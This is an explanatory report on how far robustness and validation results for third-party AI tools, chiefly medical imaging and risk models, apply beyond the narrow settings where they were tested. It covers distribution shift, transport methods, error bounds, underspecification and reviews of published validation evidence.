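# How far academic robustness results apply to third-party AI systems validated only in narrow settings

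## What a robustness result says, and about which system

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep a stated level of performance when stated conditions change. Researchers measure it by changing a condition, such as the amount of noise in an image or the hospital that supplies the patients, and recording how much performance falls. They often test a third-party system, meaning one that a different organisation built, and the test often covers a single hospital, dataset or version of a model. Other organisations then use the system in settings that the test did not cover.

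A robustness result describes one system under the conditions the researchers tested. It supports a claim about other conditions only with a further argument that links them to the tested ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) makes the same point about test scores in machine learning. A score measures performance on one dataset and one task, and anyone who draws a wider conclusion must state the extra assumptions it needs and support them with evidence.

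### A relation with four parts

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness depends on what must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates, so a system can be robust in one context and fragile in another. The paper draws on the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who define robustness as a relation among a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target is whatever must stay stable, usually a measure of performance. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the scanner that produces the images. The domain is the range of changes that count, which depends on where people will use the system. The tolerance is the loss that users can accept, which is smaller for a tool that guides treatment than for a spam filter.

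Let P₀ be performance under the original conditions, P(m) performance after a change m, D the domain and α the tolerance. The system is robust if P₀ − P(m) ≤ α for every m in D. If D contains ten scanners and performance falls by more than α on one of them, the system is not robust over D, even if its average across the ten is good.

The choice of target alone can determine whether models count as robust, because their ranking can hold steady when their scores don't. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers long used to compare models. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, following the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order from best to worst stayed the same.

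Leaving out the domain causes a different problem. Tamponi and colleagues point to an international technical report on neural networks, since adopted in Europe, that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. There are mathematical reasons to think this definition is too demanding. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a model that labels pictures of handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever the model labels a picture "2", it must give the same label to every realistic picture that differs by less than some fixed amount. Suppose also that any realistic picture can be turned into any other by gradual steps, each producing another realistic picture. If a picture labelled "2" is changed into one with a different label, and each step is smaller than the fixed amount, then every picture along the way must be labelled "2", including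 the last, which is a contradiction. So the only models that can meet the requirement are those that label every realistic picture "2" and those that label none of them "2".

Hornischer's main theorem gives a similar result from more general principles, without the assumption about gradual steps. A robustness claim can avoid this result by letting the safety margin vary from input to input or by stating robustness as a probability. The proof concerns small changes to single inputs and does not directly apply to a move to a new hospital, but it shows that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere by a fixed margin.

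### Turning a slogan into a claim

Suppose a company sells a tool that marks chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, and a university team reports that "this scan-reading tool is robust". With all four parts included, the finding is more specific. It might be that version 2.3 of the tool flags at least 87 of every 100 collapsed lungs when image noise doubles, compared with 90 on ordinary images. That result would cover X-rays of adults in the emergency department of one city hospital, all taken on one manufacturer's scanners.

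That is a robustness claim. It names the system, the performance that must hold, the change, the setting and the tolerated loss (three collapsed lungs in a hundred). The tested conditions are the patients, images, equipment, task and software version that the team sampled. Plenty lies outside them:

- X-rays from another manufacturer's scanner;
- children, or intensive-care patients whom staff X-ray lying down;
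- version 2.4, even if the company describes the update as minor;
- a hospital where the tool sorts the overnight queue with no radiologist present, when in the study it gave a second opinion after a radiologist had looked.

The team varied only noise, so the results don't cover blur either. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues stress in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to the others.

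The tool might do well in all these situations, or better than in the study, but intuition is a poor guide to whether it will. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) note in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that more careful measurement at the new site can make a model perform worse, because the model learned from less carefully measured data.

### What the numbers measure

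Most tools of this sort give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes an alert threshold, say 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the invented tool processes 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a collapsed lung, and raises an alarm on 90 of those 100 and on 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of X-rays without a collapsed lung that it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, also 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. At a clinic where only 20 X-rays in 1,000 show a collapsed lung, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 16%.

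Academic papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a single figure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. If we randomly pick one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour from this group, ADNEX gives the woman with the malignant tumour the higher risk about 91 times in 100.

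The AUROC depends only on how ADNEX ranks the women, so a robustness result based on it can miss errors in the probabilities themselves. Doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would put all the women below that threshold, so none would be referred for advanced surgery, but the AUROC would still be 0.91.

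EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a milder case. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same period, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Whether EuroSCORE was robust over that decade depends on whether the requirement was a stable AUROC or predicted risks that matched actual mortality.

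Buyers do not always get basic performance figures. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the public summaries of the 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024 and found complete sensitivity and specificity figures for fewer than one in five.

### Natural changes and deliberate attacks

Natural changes, such as new scanners, older patients and poor lighting, occur whether or not they harm the system. An attacker chooses a change because it does harm, for example by putting a small sticker on a stop sign so that a model classifies the sign as a speed limit sign. A claim about robustness to attacks therefore has to include a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows about the system and can do to it.

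Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies that both test convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model, by comparing AUROC before and after a change. In the first, researchers subjected a model that detects kidney cancer in microscope images of tissue to six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Either team could fairly report a robustness result for a disease-detecting image classifier, but a hospital would learn little about new patient populations from the first study or about tampering from the second.

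### Where the test data came from

Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as the data used to build it, typically by setting some cases aside at random. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this supports a conclusion about new cases from that source if the model had no contact with the test data, the cases are independent draws from one population and there are enough of them. But it can fail to reveal what the model's performance depends on. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures, with data from several sites, that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set. When the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex and other patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on factors such as scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely above chance.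 Much of the model's apparent performance had come from circumstances surrounding the X-ray, which were also present in the random test set.

External validation tests a model on data from a source that played no part in building it, usually another hospital or region. Medical researchers also count data from a later period at the same hospital, but this is a weaker test because much of the equipment and staff may be the same. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation "only a snapshot". They give the example of a model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. A team testing the model at one hospital could have published a discouraging result or an excellent one, and either would have been accurate for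 that hospital.

Tests of language models raise the same issue. The US standards agency NIST, in its report AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Neither figure measures the model's accuracy on other kinds of questions.

Local validation is testing by or for a deployer on its own data, before or during use. It is the most direct way to answer the deployer's question. In one form, silent validation, the system runs on live cases but staff do not see the output. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, a 2023 correspondence in *Nature Medicine*, argues that external validation has become the de facto final test before use because studies of real-world usefulness are rare.

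### Who builds, who tests and who uses

A third-party system involves a developer that builds it, a deployer that uses it and an evaluator that tests it, each with only a partial view of the system. One organisation can hold two of these roles, as when a hospital tests a tool it has bought.

A robustness result may come from tests of a bare model, which is only part of what a deployer will run. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The difference mattered in a Chinese court case about AlienChat, a chatbot application that produced obscene material. The court put the fault with the application's developers and not with the underlying model, because it found that components around the model had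 drawn out the behaviour.

The evaluator usually has black-box access, which means sending inputs and observing outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes this from white-box access to the model's inner workings and from outside-the-box access to code, documentation and data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive the training data for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

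Black-box access is enough to measure a fall in performance, since that takes only inputs, outputs and correct answers. But an evaluator with only this access can't be sure that the test cases were absent from the training data or that the outputs are genuine. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated several kinds of audit. Extra queries and a larger auditing model helped more than access to the classifier's internals in estimating how differently it treats two groups. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained for the purpose, so the relative value of internal access may differ for commercial products.

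The developer knows the training data but not the place of use, and some relevant facts about that place are not recorded in any database. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. Individual clinicians recorded between roughly 0 and 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. A follow-up survey found that clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked and in what they counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this field would receive different information about the same patient from different doctors.

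The deployer knows its own patients and equipment but often doesn't know what data the product was trained or tested on. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined public documentation for 14 medical AI products. All 14 specified what input the product takes, five disclosed where the training data came from, and two named the instruments that produced it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 95.5% of devices lacked a demographic description of the test patients. These counts cover public documents, and a regulator or a persistent buyer may obtain more. But *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) reports that the package inserts of radiology software approved in Japan do not break down performance by scanner manufacturer. A hospital that relies on those inserts cannot tell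 whether anyone tested the product on a scanner like its own.

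## Theory: when a result carries over to a new setting

A hospital that cannot find out whether anyone tested a tool on a scanner like its own has to reason from the results it has. That reasoning cannot succeed without assumptions because, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the new setting might contain inputs that never occur in the old one. A deployer that makes an assumption about what stays the same can often calculate how performance will change, but it is hard to know which assumption holds.

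### Three kinds of distribution shift

A new setting can differ in its inputs, in how common each outcome is, or in the relation between the two.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the outcome for any given input stays the same. Suppose a tool that predicts heart attacks is moved from a general practice to a specialist hospital. The hospital's patients are older and have higher blood pressure, but a 70-year-old with a given set of readings has the same risk in either place.

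Under label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Lipton and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a pneumonia detector in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it.

Under concept shift, the outcome associated with a given input changes. For example, the risks predicted by EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery model, rose while actual mortality fell, which means that patients with the same score were surviving more often.

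These categories overlap, because label shift also changes how likely each label is for a given input. A patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an epidemic than in summer. A deployer who assumes covariate shift and keeps the summer probabilities will underestimate the risk for every coughing patient.

Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that knowing what causes what helps in choosing between the assumptions. A diagnostic model infers a cause, the disease, from its effects, the symptoms. If a new hospital sees a different mix of patients, the disease may be more common there, but it should produce the same symptoms. Sensitivity and specificity then carry over, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, does not. A prognostic model instead predicts an effect,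 such as a later heart attack, from causes such as age and cholesterol. A new mix of patients then means a new mix of inputs, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes.

All this assumes that the two hospitals differ only in how common the causes are, not in how they produce effects. Van Amsterdam checked the prediction against 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models and found that the AUROC did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak. The theory also implies that if a model's AUROC and calibration both stay the same at a second hospital, the two hospitals probably had similar patients, and the study is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

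Whether a result carries over also depends on the type of data. The 2024 paper *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* describes changes in the inputs as the usual problem in computer vision, because people give the same picture the same label wherever they see it. In tables of records about people, concept shift is common because the tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. This is a reason not to expect lessons from photograph classifiers to hold for hospital risk scores.

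### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose a diagnostic tool has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and 10% of the patients in the validation study had the disease. Out of 1,000 of these patients, the tool flags 80 of the 100 with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it, so its positive predictive value is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Out of 1,000 patients at a clinic where the prevalence is 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 with the disease and 98 of the 980 without it, so its positive predictive value falls to 16 out of 114, or 14%.

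The tool is still as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. As *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) explains, sensitivity is measured only among sick patients and specificity only among healthy ones, so neither depends on what share of patients are sick. A deployer who knows the local prevalence can therefore do this calculation before buying the tool.

The calculation assumes label shift. It is wrong if the clinic's patients have milder disease that is harder to see, or if the clinic moves the alert threshold, as hospitals do with sepsis models. Moving the threshold changes both sensitivity and specificity.

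Lipton and colleagues also reverse the calculation to estimate prevalence from the alarms alone. In the example, the tool flags 17% of patients in the study and 11.4% at the clinic. Clinic staff who don't know the prevalence can subtract the 10% false alarm rate from 11.4% and divide by 0.7, the difference between the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, to get 2%. The method works with black-box access and without correct answers from the clinic, which makes it attractive for third-party products. But if a noisy new scanner triggered extra false alarms, the alarm rate would also rise, and the method would overestimate prevalence.

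### Reweighting old test data

A similar calculation adjusts for covariate shift. Suppose a test set contained 800 patients under 65 and 200 older ones, and the tool made errors on 5% of the younger patients and 15% of the older ones, or 7% overall. At a hospital where 60% of patients are over 65, the evaluator can count each younger test patient as half a patient and each older one as three, which raises the estimated error rate to 11%. At a hospital where more than 80% of patients are under 65, the estimate would fall below 7%.

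Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) extend this to many variables at once in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*. They train a second model to estimate the odds that a case like each old test case would come from the new setting, and use those odds as weights. The method needs inputs from the new setting but no outcomes, and it works even if the prediction model describes reality poorly. It requires that outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in both settings, and that every kind of case in the new setting can occur in the old data. Statisticians call the second condition positivity, or overlap.

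Suppose the new hospital also treats children, but the test set included none. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because there are no children's cases to weight. The evaluator could fit a curve of error against age among the adults and extend it to younger ages, but many curves that give the same errors for adults give different errors for children, and the observed data cannot rule any of them out. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) explains this problem in detail.

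An evaluator can check for overlap, though this becomes difficult when there are many variables. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) points out that the other condition, an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes, cannot be tested without outcomes from the new setting. Deployers often cannot even calculate a reweighted result, because they need either the individual test cases or results for each relevant group. For example, a hospital cannot reweight by scanner manufacturer if the vendor publishes only a single overall figure.

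In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) show how a gap in overlap can affect a conclusion. They used data from a randomised trial of two text messages, one offering a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other directing people to walk-in clinics. They deleted all the women from the data, then tried to estimate the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, against 21% of the others.

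The kits had worked better for men, so analysing only the clinic's men gave too high a figure for the whole clinic, as did assuming that women respond as men do. If nothing is assumed about women, the kit offer might persuade every woman to take a test or put every woman off. Leaving age differences aside, the effect across the whole clinic could then be anywhere from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 71. Zivich and colleagues narrowed this range by adding outside information about how women respond. Accurate information brought the estimate close to the full trial's result, while information with the wrong sign led to an overestimate.

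### The assumption that licenses transport

Reweighting is legitimate only for some variables, and the data do not reveal which. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal account of this for the effects of actions, such as the effect of switching on an alerting tool. Their basic transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the groups z.

Here do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately, as in an experiment, and the star marks the new population. The formula takes the effect in each group from the old population and the size of each group from the new one.

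Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that, with the tool switched on, staff treat 90% of patients under 65 in time and 60% of older patients. If 70% of the Los Angeles patients are under 65, the overall rate is 81%. For a New York hospital where 40% of patients are under 65, the formula gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60%, or 72%.

That 72% depends on the assumption that the tool has the same effect on patients of a given age in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in a diagram of causes and effects, with a marker at each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. The formula is valid here if the diagram has a marker at age and none at the outcome. If every mechanism has a marker, the two populations share nothing that would justify using results from one in the other.

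Age is a relatively safe choice because it affects how people respond and nothing else in the diagram determines it. Pearl and Bareinboim contrast it with language proficiency. Suppose the researchers record proficiency but not age, and find that New Yorkers are more proficient. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age but learned the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and reweighting would introduce an error. The recorded data look the same in both cases, so the researchers need outside knowledge about the two cities to tell which explanation is right.

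Many variables in hospital data resemble proficiency more than age. An evaluator might find that a tool does worse at night and reweight its results by the new hospital's share of night-time patients. But if the tool does worse because one junior doctor covers the test hospital's wards at night, the adjustment will give the wrong estimate for a hospital with a full night team.

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers have listed many threats to external validity but rarely state the conditions under which a result carries over. They suggest that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. A hospital that relies on a study from elsewhere is also assuming that the result carries over, even if nobody writes that down.

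### An upper limit on error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take a different approach. They do not assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Instead they prove an upper limit on the error in the new setting:

new error ≤ old error + ½ × divergence + λ.

The divergence measures how different the old and new inputs are, relative to a given class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares, across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single model in the class achieves, adding its error in the old setting to its error in the new one.

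Suppose the best joint model has an error of 0.01 in the old setting and 0.02 in the new one, so λ is 0.03. If the model being assessed has an error of 0.05 in the old setting and the divergence between the settings is 0.40, its error in the new setting is at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.28, where 0.20 is half the divergence.

1. On old inputs, the product and the best joint model disagree at most 6% of the time, since at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree.
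2. On new inputs they can disagree at most 20 percentage points more often, because half the divergence is 0.20. That makes 26%.
3. The product is wrong on a new input only if it disagrees with the best joint model or if that model is wrong too. Adding the model's error of 2% gives 28%.

A deployer of a closed product can usually estimate only the first term, by taking the old error from a published study or the vendor's documents. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both settings, but not correct answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. The deployer has its own inputs but rarely the developer's, and it may not know what class of models the product belongs to. Estimating λ requires correct answers from both settings. A deployer with enough correct answers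 from its own setting could measure the product's error there directly and would not need the bound.

The limit of 0.28 is an upper bound on the error rate, not a forecast. The true rate could be 5% or lower if the product happens to handle the new inputs well. The bound can be very loose because it covers every model in the class and the least favourable arrangement of errors.

The limit gets looser still when the divergence has to be estimated from samples, because the full theorem then adds a term for sampling error. For a linear classifier with 99 input variables, at 95% confidence, that term is about 0.22 even with a million inputs from each setting. With 10,000 inputs from each, it is about 1.8, which makes the limit uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. The term is larger for modern neural networks, which are far more flexible than a linear classifier.

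The theorem is more useful for showing what can go wrong. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings, and further testing in the old setting cannot help. If λ is small, the remaining risk comes from unfamiliar inputs, which a deployer can look for.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

So far this section has treated the product as fixed, but the developer's training procedure could have produced many different models with the same test score, and which one it ships is a matter of chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the original source. Those models may still behave differently in other settings.

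They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. The early growth in infections depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so early data can only be used to estimate the difference. Infections initially grow at 20% a day for a disease with a transmission rate of 0.3 a day and an average recovery time of ten days, and also for one with a transmission rate of 0.7 a day and an average recovery time of two days. In the model, the first disease peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%. A forecaster who fits the early data perfectly could predict either peak.

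D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

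The spread depended on the type of change, so underspecification does not make performance unpredictable under every shift. The spread was only about 0.3 points when the researchers altered brightness. On a separate set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions, it was about twice the spread on comparable ordinary images.

Differences between versions did appear in medical systems intended for real use. The team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last training stage. They then tested the versions on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two versions had almost equally accurate predicted probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but their accuracy differed clearly on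 the new one.

Choosing the model with the highest test accuracy may not improve performance in a new setting. D'Amour and colleagues used mostly British data to build 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, all about equally accurate on British test subjects. When they applied the scores to people from other backgrounds, the correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data often does rise together across models of different designs and sizes, but that pattern is little help in choosing between near-identical genetic scores.

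Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading cues. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that performs well on such data will tend to use the ink, so a study of one version is a reasonable guide to the others. With underspecification, a study of one version may be a poor guide to the next. A vendor could retrain its product, confirm that the test score is unchanged and ship an update that behaves differently on a customer's scanner. An outside evaluation of the previous version would not reveal the change.

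### The untested share of use

Safety claims often rest on a run of tests without a failure. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%.

The 0.1% limit on the failure rate applies only to the conditions from which the evaluator drew the tests. It also depends on Freiesleben and Zezulka's requirements for any test score, including that the cases are independent draws from one population. Suppose 2% of real use falls outside the tested conditions. The tests put no limit on the failure rate there, so without further assumptions it could be 100%. The overall limit is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.1%.

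That is 21 times the figure the evaluator would naturally report, and almost all of it comes from the untested 2%. With 3 million failure-free tests of the same kind, the limit would still be about 2.0%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that if two explanations fit all the evidence equally well, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right.

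The calculation also assumes that someone knows how much use falls outside the tested conditions. A deployer can sometimes estimate this from its own records, for example by counting scans from machines whose manufacturer the study did not include. The count will miss differences that nobody records, such as how thoroughly doctors question their patients.

### Whether the worst case is realistic

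The limit of 2.1% may seem too pessimistic because it assumes that the product fails in every untested case, which hardly anyone expects. Lowering it to 0.5% would require showing that the product fails in no more than about 20% of those cases. For many products that is a modest claim, and there are several ways to argue for it.

One argument is physical. Suppose a lane-keeping camera has passed 3,000 tests in dense fog, and the untested 2% of driving takes place in light fog. Light fog hides less of the road markings, so engineers might argue that the failure rate is no higher there and that the upper limit on the overall failure rate stays near 0.1%. This holds only if the software fails no more often when more of the markings are visible, which requires separate evidence for a neural network.

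*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) takes a statistical approach. It tests how well the result at one site can be predicted from the result at another, using 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. When the predictions adjusted only for visible differences between participants, such as age and education, the true results fell outside the predicted ranges too often. But the hidden differences were usually no larger than the visible ones when both were measured on standardised scales. Prediction ranges based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ranges.

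This is good evidence that natural differences between settings seldom resemble those an adversary would choose. It is less clear how far this helps a buyer of AI products, because Jin and colleagues studied the effects measured in experiments, not the error rates of models, and the laboratories were trying to copy one another. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. A hospital that uses a tool on children after it was tested on adults is closer to that case.

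Causal knowledge might also justify a tighter limit, but researchers disagree about how much it helps in practice. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes methods that build clinical prediction models only from variables with a direct causal link to the outcome, because such links are thought less likely than accidental correlations to change between hospitals.

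*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests this question on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. It reports that models using every available variable were, without exception, more accurate than models using only causal variables, both in the original setting and in new settings. Accuracy also fell at least as much for the causal models when the setting changed.

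*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the experiment did not meet the theory's conditions. The relation between several causal variables and the outcome had changed between settings, while some non-causal variables had stayed stable. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does little to help a deployer, who would need to know in advance which relations will hold. In these 16 tasks, labelling a variable as causal did not reliably show whether its relation to the outcome would hold.

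If nobody can defend such an argument, a few tests can replace it. Suppose an evaluator draws 14 cases at random from the untested conditions and the product handles all of them correctly. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions then drops from 100% to about 19%, and the overall limit drops from 2.1% to about 0.5%. Confidence in the overall limit is at least 90%, because two separate limits now have to hold. These 14 tests lower the overall limit far more than millions of further tests in conditions already tested could.

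## Reviews of what published validation studies cover

Before running its own tests, a deployer can check which conditions published studies have covered. Medicine has the best records because medical researchers list the AI products on sale and search for every published test of them.

### Published evidence for products on sale

In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on AI radiology products with a CE mark, the certification that medical devices need for sale in the European Union. Their review updates *Artificial intelligence in radiology* by Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), which found papers for 36 of 100 products in 2020. By March 2023 there were 173 products, and 66% had at least one paper. Products tend to gather papers as they age. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper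 rose from 39% to 81%. Given the overall figure of 66%, this implies that only about half of the newer products had one.

The papers themselves also changed:

| Feature of the study | 237 papers in the 2020 review | 421 papers added by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data from more than one centre | 30.0% | 40.9% |
| Scanners from more than one manufacturer | 24.9% | 33.7% |
| No vendor funding or authorship | 48.9% | 44.7% |
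| Data from more than one country | 14.8% | 10.5% |
| Prospective design (researchers planned the study before collecting the data) | 19.0% | 15.7% |

The rises in multicentre and multi-manufacturer data are statistically significant, but the three falls are not. For multinational data, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. Newer studies therefore cover more hospitals and scanners, but show no sign of covering more countries. Most of the newer studies (57%) measured the product's standalone accuracy. About 24% examined its effect on radiologists' judgements, treatment, patients or costs, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know if its radiologists will work alongside the tool.

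European law requires makers to supply clinical evidence for certification but not to publish it, so the 34% of products without papers may include some that did well in large private studies. Searches also miss papers. Antonissen and colleagues found 274 of the 421 newer papers through PubMed, an index of medical research, and the other 147 in a product register and on vendors' websites. Having a paper doesn't mean that a product performed well, because the reviewers counted studies regardless of their results.

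The lack of a published validation study is harder to excuse in digital pathology, where software analyses scanned tissue slides. Laboratories prepare and stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so a result from one may not hold at another. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 products on the European and British markets and found peer-reviewed external validation for 11 of them (42%), or 14 if preprints count. The external tests included between about 15 and about 6,500 patients. Most used slides from one to three sources, and about two thirds of those that named their scanners used only one type. Of the 26 products, 24 had reached the market under older rules that let makers certify their own software, so no outside body had to examine the unpublished evidence.

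The US regulator publishes summaries of the devices it authorises. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to analyse 1,227 of them. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from about 20% to over 50%, while the share that mentioned prospective testing stayed near 10%. On a sample of 78 devices, the model's results matched those of human readers about 90% of the time on each feature. Some of the rise may reflect fuller disclosure rather than wider testing, but the European papers show the same pattern of more sites without more prospective studies.

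### One study, one overall figure

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 studies of 252 radiology products. For 135 of the products, they found only one study, the kind of evidence Van Calster and colleagues call a snapshot. Nine products had ten or more studies, including the chest X-ray tool Lunit Insight CXR, which had 34.

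Few of the studies report how performance varied between groups of patients. Although 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, only 77 also gave the product's performance in each group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report performance by group.

An overall figure leaves room for much worse performance in part of the population. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, 47 of them women, and a tool finds 84 of the 100. If all 16 missed patients were women, the tool found only 31 of the 47 women, a sensitivity of 66%. In general, the lowest possible sensitivity in a group is

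1 − (1 − S) / x,

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients with the disease. When the formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero. For a group that makes up 14% of those patients, an overall sensitivity of 84% is therefore compatible with a sensitivity of zero, since the tool could have missed all 14. Such extremes are improbable, but a study that gives only the overall figure cannot exclude them.

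Many studies are also too small to give reliable results by sex. Walston and colleagues calculate that estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points for each sex takes about 139 men and 139 women with the disease. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, a study needs about 2,800 people in all. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets the team checked, 14 were probably too small to compare men and women reliably.

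### When narrow studies add up

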